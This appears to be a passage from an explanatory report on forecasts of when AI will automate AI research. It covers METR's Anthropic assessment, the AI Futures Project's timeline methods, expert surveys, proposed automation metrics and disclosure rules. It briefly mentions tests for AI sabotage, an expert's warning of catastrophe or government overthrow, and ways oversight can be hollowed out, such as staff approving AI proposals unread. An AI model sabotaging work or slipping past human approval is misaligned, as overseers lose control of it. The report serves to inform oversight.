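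METR studied only Anthropic, which arranged the assessment because it expected to accelerate. If every developer's pace varies from year to year, one that invites evaluators in a fast year will look faster than the rest. The public ECI record has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024, so it doesn't show that the industry as a whole has doubled its pace, although other companies could also have accelerated with models they haven't released. Anthropic's result shows that AI can probably speed up a leading developer's progress substantially. METR or another evaluator would need similar access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including their unreleased models, to find out whether it has done so there.

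## How forecasters combine the signals

METR's estimate describes how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026. Forecasting when AI will take over AI research requires choosing a signal, deciding what value would count as a takeover, and estimating when the trend will reach that value. Forecasters disagree about each step, and their dates for very capable AI range from 2027 to the late 2040s.

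### Three routes to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when what it calls an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The update estimates the date in three ways, from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue.

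The group's original method projected the trend in METR's time horizons forward to the date when they would be long enough for an automated coder. Nobody knows how long that is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. If horizons double every four months, requiring a work-year instead of a work-month delays the forecast date by 14 months. People also disagree about whether the doubling will speed up, which can change the forecast greatly.

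The group now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group tracks the gain above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a regular interval:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20x. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table applies the formula from mid-August and changes one of his estimates at a time, using other values the group mentions.

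| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32x | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | Spring 2030 |

The doubling time is the weakest of the three numbers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, so the gain over 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, then to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought it was longer. But the first survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and its result was so close to 1x that a small error in it changes the doubling time a lot. If both survey answers were 20% too high, the gain grew 56-fold instead of 12-fold.

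The AI Futures Project bases its revenue method on the fact that AI revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. It expects revenue growth to slow, and assumes a current rate of 5x to 7x a year. It then guesses what the leading developer's annual revenue would be when it had just built an automated coder. If that were ten times its present revenue, the developer would reach it in 14 months at 7x annual growth, or 17 months at 5x. The group acknowledges that revenue also depends on factors other than capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company gives to customers.

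All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for confidence. It is not a very strong reason, because the same few people chose the thresholds for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit their existing views may have influenced them. Lifland also saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift estimates.

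Each author weights the three methods, and the group's full model combines their forecasts using those weights. The authors then adjust the result by judgement. Halstead reduced the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, mainly to account for factors missing from the model. Lifland also moved his dates later, because the model might contain mistakes and developers might run short of training data. All these forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, so a deliberate pause would not prove them wrong.

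### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The group also forecasts by comparing events with what its old scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted for the same date. It estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates. In August it put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo thought a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

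The grade depends on which predictions are included. Second Thoughts, a blog, criticised an earlier version that put the pace at 65%. Benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for most of that figure, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Uplift fell short partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

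The criticism is fair, because uplift, the prediction most relevant to whether AI will automate research, was far behind. The group also counts some misses that the percentage doesn't capture well. For instance, the scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

### Forecasts that were too slow

METR's estimate implies that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which reverses the earlier assessment of uplift. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

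The group had also erred the year before by moving its dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the forecasting model published with *AI 2027* with one that put full coding automation three to five years later. A significant part of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

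Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15x to 1.3x speed-up in 2026 also looks too low, though perhaps not by much. If he meant the average over the year, his forecast isn't directly comparable to METR's figure for October. If AI's contribution rose steadily from nothing in January to 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November, the average over those ten months would be about 1.3x, at the top of his range.

The sizes of all these errors depend on METR's central estimate being right. METR would not be surprised by an overall factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, as Greenblatt predicted.

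### New dates since 5 November

After METR's report, every author of the AI Futures update expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The group tried several methods:

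| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

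Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas to pursue. Many forecasters expect it to be the last important contribution from human researchers. In preliminary tests, however, P-Zero Research found that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at it as human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

The February 2027 date is the most dramatic and probably the least reliable. The group got it by discarding every simulation that didn't reach a speed-up of 1.7x by November 2026, which was more than 96% of them with Kokotajlo's settings. The remaining simulations have the most extreme assumptions, so they predict very fast progress afterwards. If the model was wrong for some other reason, such as a mistake in its structure, these simulations are not a good guide. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later. The group has not worked out why its model failed.

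The other rows are not independent, because several use Anthropic's figures about itself. The automation levels cover only half a year, so extending them by another year is risky. Still, the simplest method gives a date in 2027 without assuming further acceleration, so readers who reject the February date don't have to reject the whole forecast.

Cotra goes further, writing that if today's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In an invented example, Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, and its pace doubles each time it completes what used to be a year of progress. The next such year takes six months, the one after it three months, then six weeks, and the whole endless series adds up to 12 months. If the pace rises by only 20% each time, the series adds up to three years. No real process can follow either series to its end, because chips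 or data would run short first. Cotra is right to call the extrapolation naive, because the date depends strongly on how much the pace rises each time, which METR did not measure.

Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of a government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He was speaking for himself, and the magazine notes that his forecast is an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think the danger is more likely to be a few years away.

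### Forecasters who did not move

Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because he already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own speed. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are now overreacting. He also warns against plans that work only if one arrives that year.

Naam thinks the forecasts themselves are wrong, because the tests behind them favour tidy tasks and OpenAI's data on its own research show slower improvement. He hardly uses Anthropic's data because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures. His evidence and METR's therefore come mostly from different companies, and each could be accurate for the company it covers.

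A report OpenAI published in November supports this reading. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a measure similar to Anthropic's index and found that its models were improving only slightly faster. Yet its researchers found AI assistance very valuable, and many employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

A forecast for 2027 could still be right, since only one company has to build an automated researcher. But OpenAI's staff also use AI heavily, and if heavy use were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, or has better models for this work. Something other than AI may also explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks. OpenAI's result is a good reason to put less weight on the most extreme dates in the table above, all of which depend on evidence from Anthropic.

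Other sceptics point out that progress so far has come with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. One complained in the magazine that METR's report "is missing too much", which is hard to dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence.

### Why a survey of AI researchers gives 2047

Other forecasts give much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A survey a year earlier had given a date 13 years later. (Language models did most of the drafting of this report from RAND, a research organisation, and its human authors checked and revised it.)

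Part of the gap comes from different definitions. An automated coder only has to write code and a superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, but the machines in the survey have to beat people at everything.

Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, however. The AI Futures forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, even when they use the same definitions.

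Weighting probably explains much of the rest. AI Futures gives great weight to AI speeding up its own development, and models that process explicitly. A survey's median counts every respondent equally, including any who doubt that the process matters or have never tried to model it. This keeps one person's theory from skewing the forecast, but it can give too little weight to a process that few respondents have studied. The survey is also three years old, so it doesn't reflect how much research AI companies have since handed over to AI.

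The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of experts. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after its median for machines that could do the work. Companies might take years to adopt such machines, but a gap that long is implausible and suggests that many respondents did not compare their two answers.

A simpler model can make disagreements like these easier to trace. Thomas Kwa built one with eight parameters that forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI R&D. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It has so few parameters that a critic can change each one and see how the forecast date changes. But Kwa's model is not an independent check on the AI Futures Model, because both could share the same mistaken assumption.

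### The data forecasters want

Better data on automation inside AI companies would help with most of these disputes. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, grouped as experimental, survey-based, operational and organisational. Companies would collect most of the figures themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention, so it matters how easily each metric can be gamed.

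One of the experimental metrics is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. The saving can depend on the size of the model. In one comparison, a newer type of neural network was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient when researchers used 30 times as much compute. A company could therefore report whichever scale gave the figure it wanted. The metric could also improve when the best models did not, if developers only reduced the compute needed for existing capabilities.

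For the survey-based group, a company could ask staff how much AI influenced each major decision, such as starting a training run or dividing compute between teams. Staff would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Researchers may not want to admit they followed an AI's advice, and the company could leave out awkward cases by deciding they were not major.

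An operational metric would use software to record how researchers spend their time. An AI would classify what is on each person's screen, for example as writing code, designing experiments or checking an AI's work. This would measure the share of time spent coding, which Kwa had to guess when he estimated Anthropic's labour uplift. The software would miss ideas that people have on a walk, and staff who know how it classifies their work could change what they leave open on the screen.

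The organisational group includes a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing production code or launching a training run. The list would take little work to compile because companies already have to make these decisions. But a company could easily make the list look stricter than its practice, for example by requiring approval for every training run while its staff approve whatever the AI proposes without reading it.

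Even honestly reported figures could arrive too late, because most of these metrics record automation that has already happened. The metrics might also barely change when a company automates the last human task holding its research back, even if progress then speeds up dramatically.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's index, that had already happened in August if we count work Claude collaborates on, but not if we count only work it leads. A warning sign like this is useful only if people agree on its definition in advance.

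More data may not produce agreement. CSET found that experts at its 2025 workshop started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same evidence differently. The reactions to METR's report partly support this, although Lifland's move from 2030 to 2027 shows that new evidence can change some people's minds a great deal. CSET still recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. METR has also run a pilot study in which experts judged what effects faster AI research would have. Company records can't capture these effects, since most would occur outside the companies.

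### What companies publish and what the law requires

Many AI developers already publish scores on tests relevant to AI research and on tests for misaligned behaviour such as sabotage. Anthropic has also published staff surveys, its total headcount, and accounts from which outsiders can roughly estimate how much of its R&D spending goes on compute. Its automation index and OpenAI's count of agent workdays measure similar things to the fourteen metrics, though neither is among them. When Chan and colleagues wrote in March, developers still needed to design the surveys of major decisions and build the software for tracking researchers' time.

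The law requires companies to disclose very little about automated AI research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but they can comply without revealing how much of their research AI does. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the models it covers, but this would not show how much compute goes to research agents. CSET also concluded that the first transparency laws do not focus on measures of automation, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

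Companies' voluntary safety policies include thresholds for automated research, but the thresholds measure different things. Anthropic's refers to the overall pace of progress. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Two companies with the same degree of automation could therefore give different answers about whether they had crossed their thresholds.

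Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees', and has compared such evaluators to bank examiners, though bank examiners do not need a bank's permission. METR told Mother Jones that limiting pressure from its staff's professional and social connections to the companies is extremely important. During the Anthropic assessment, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who turned it down. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw from the project.
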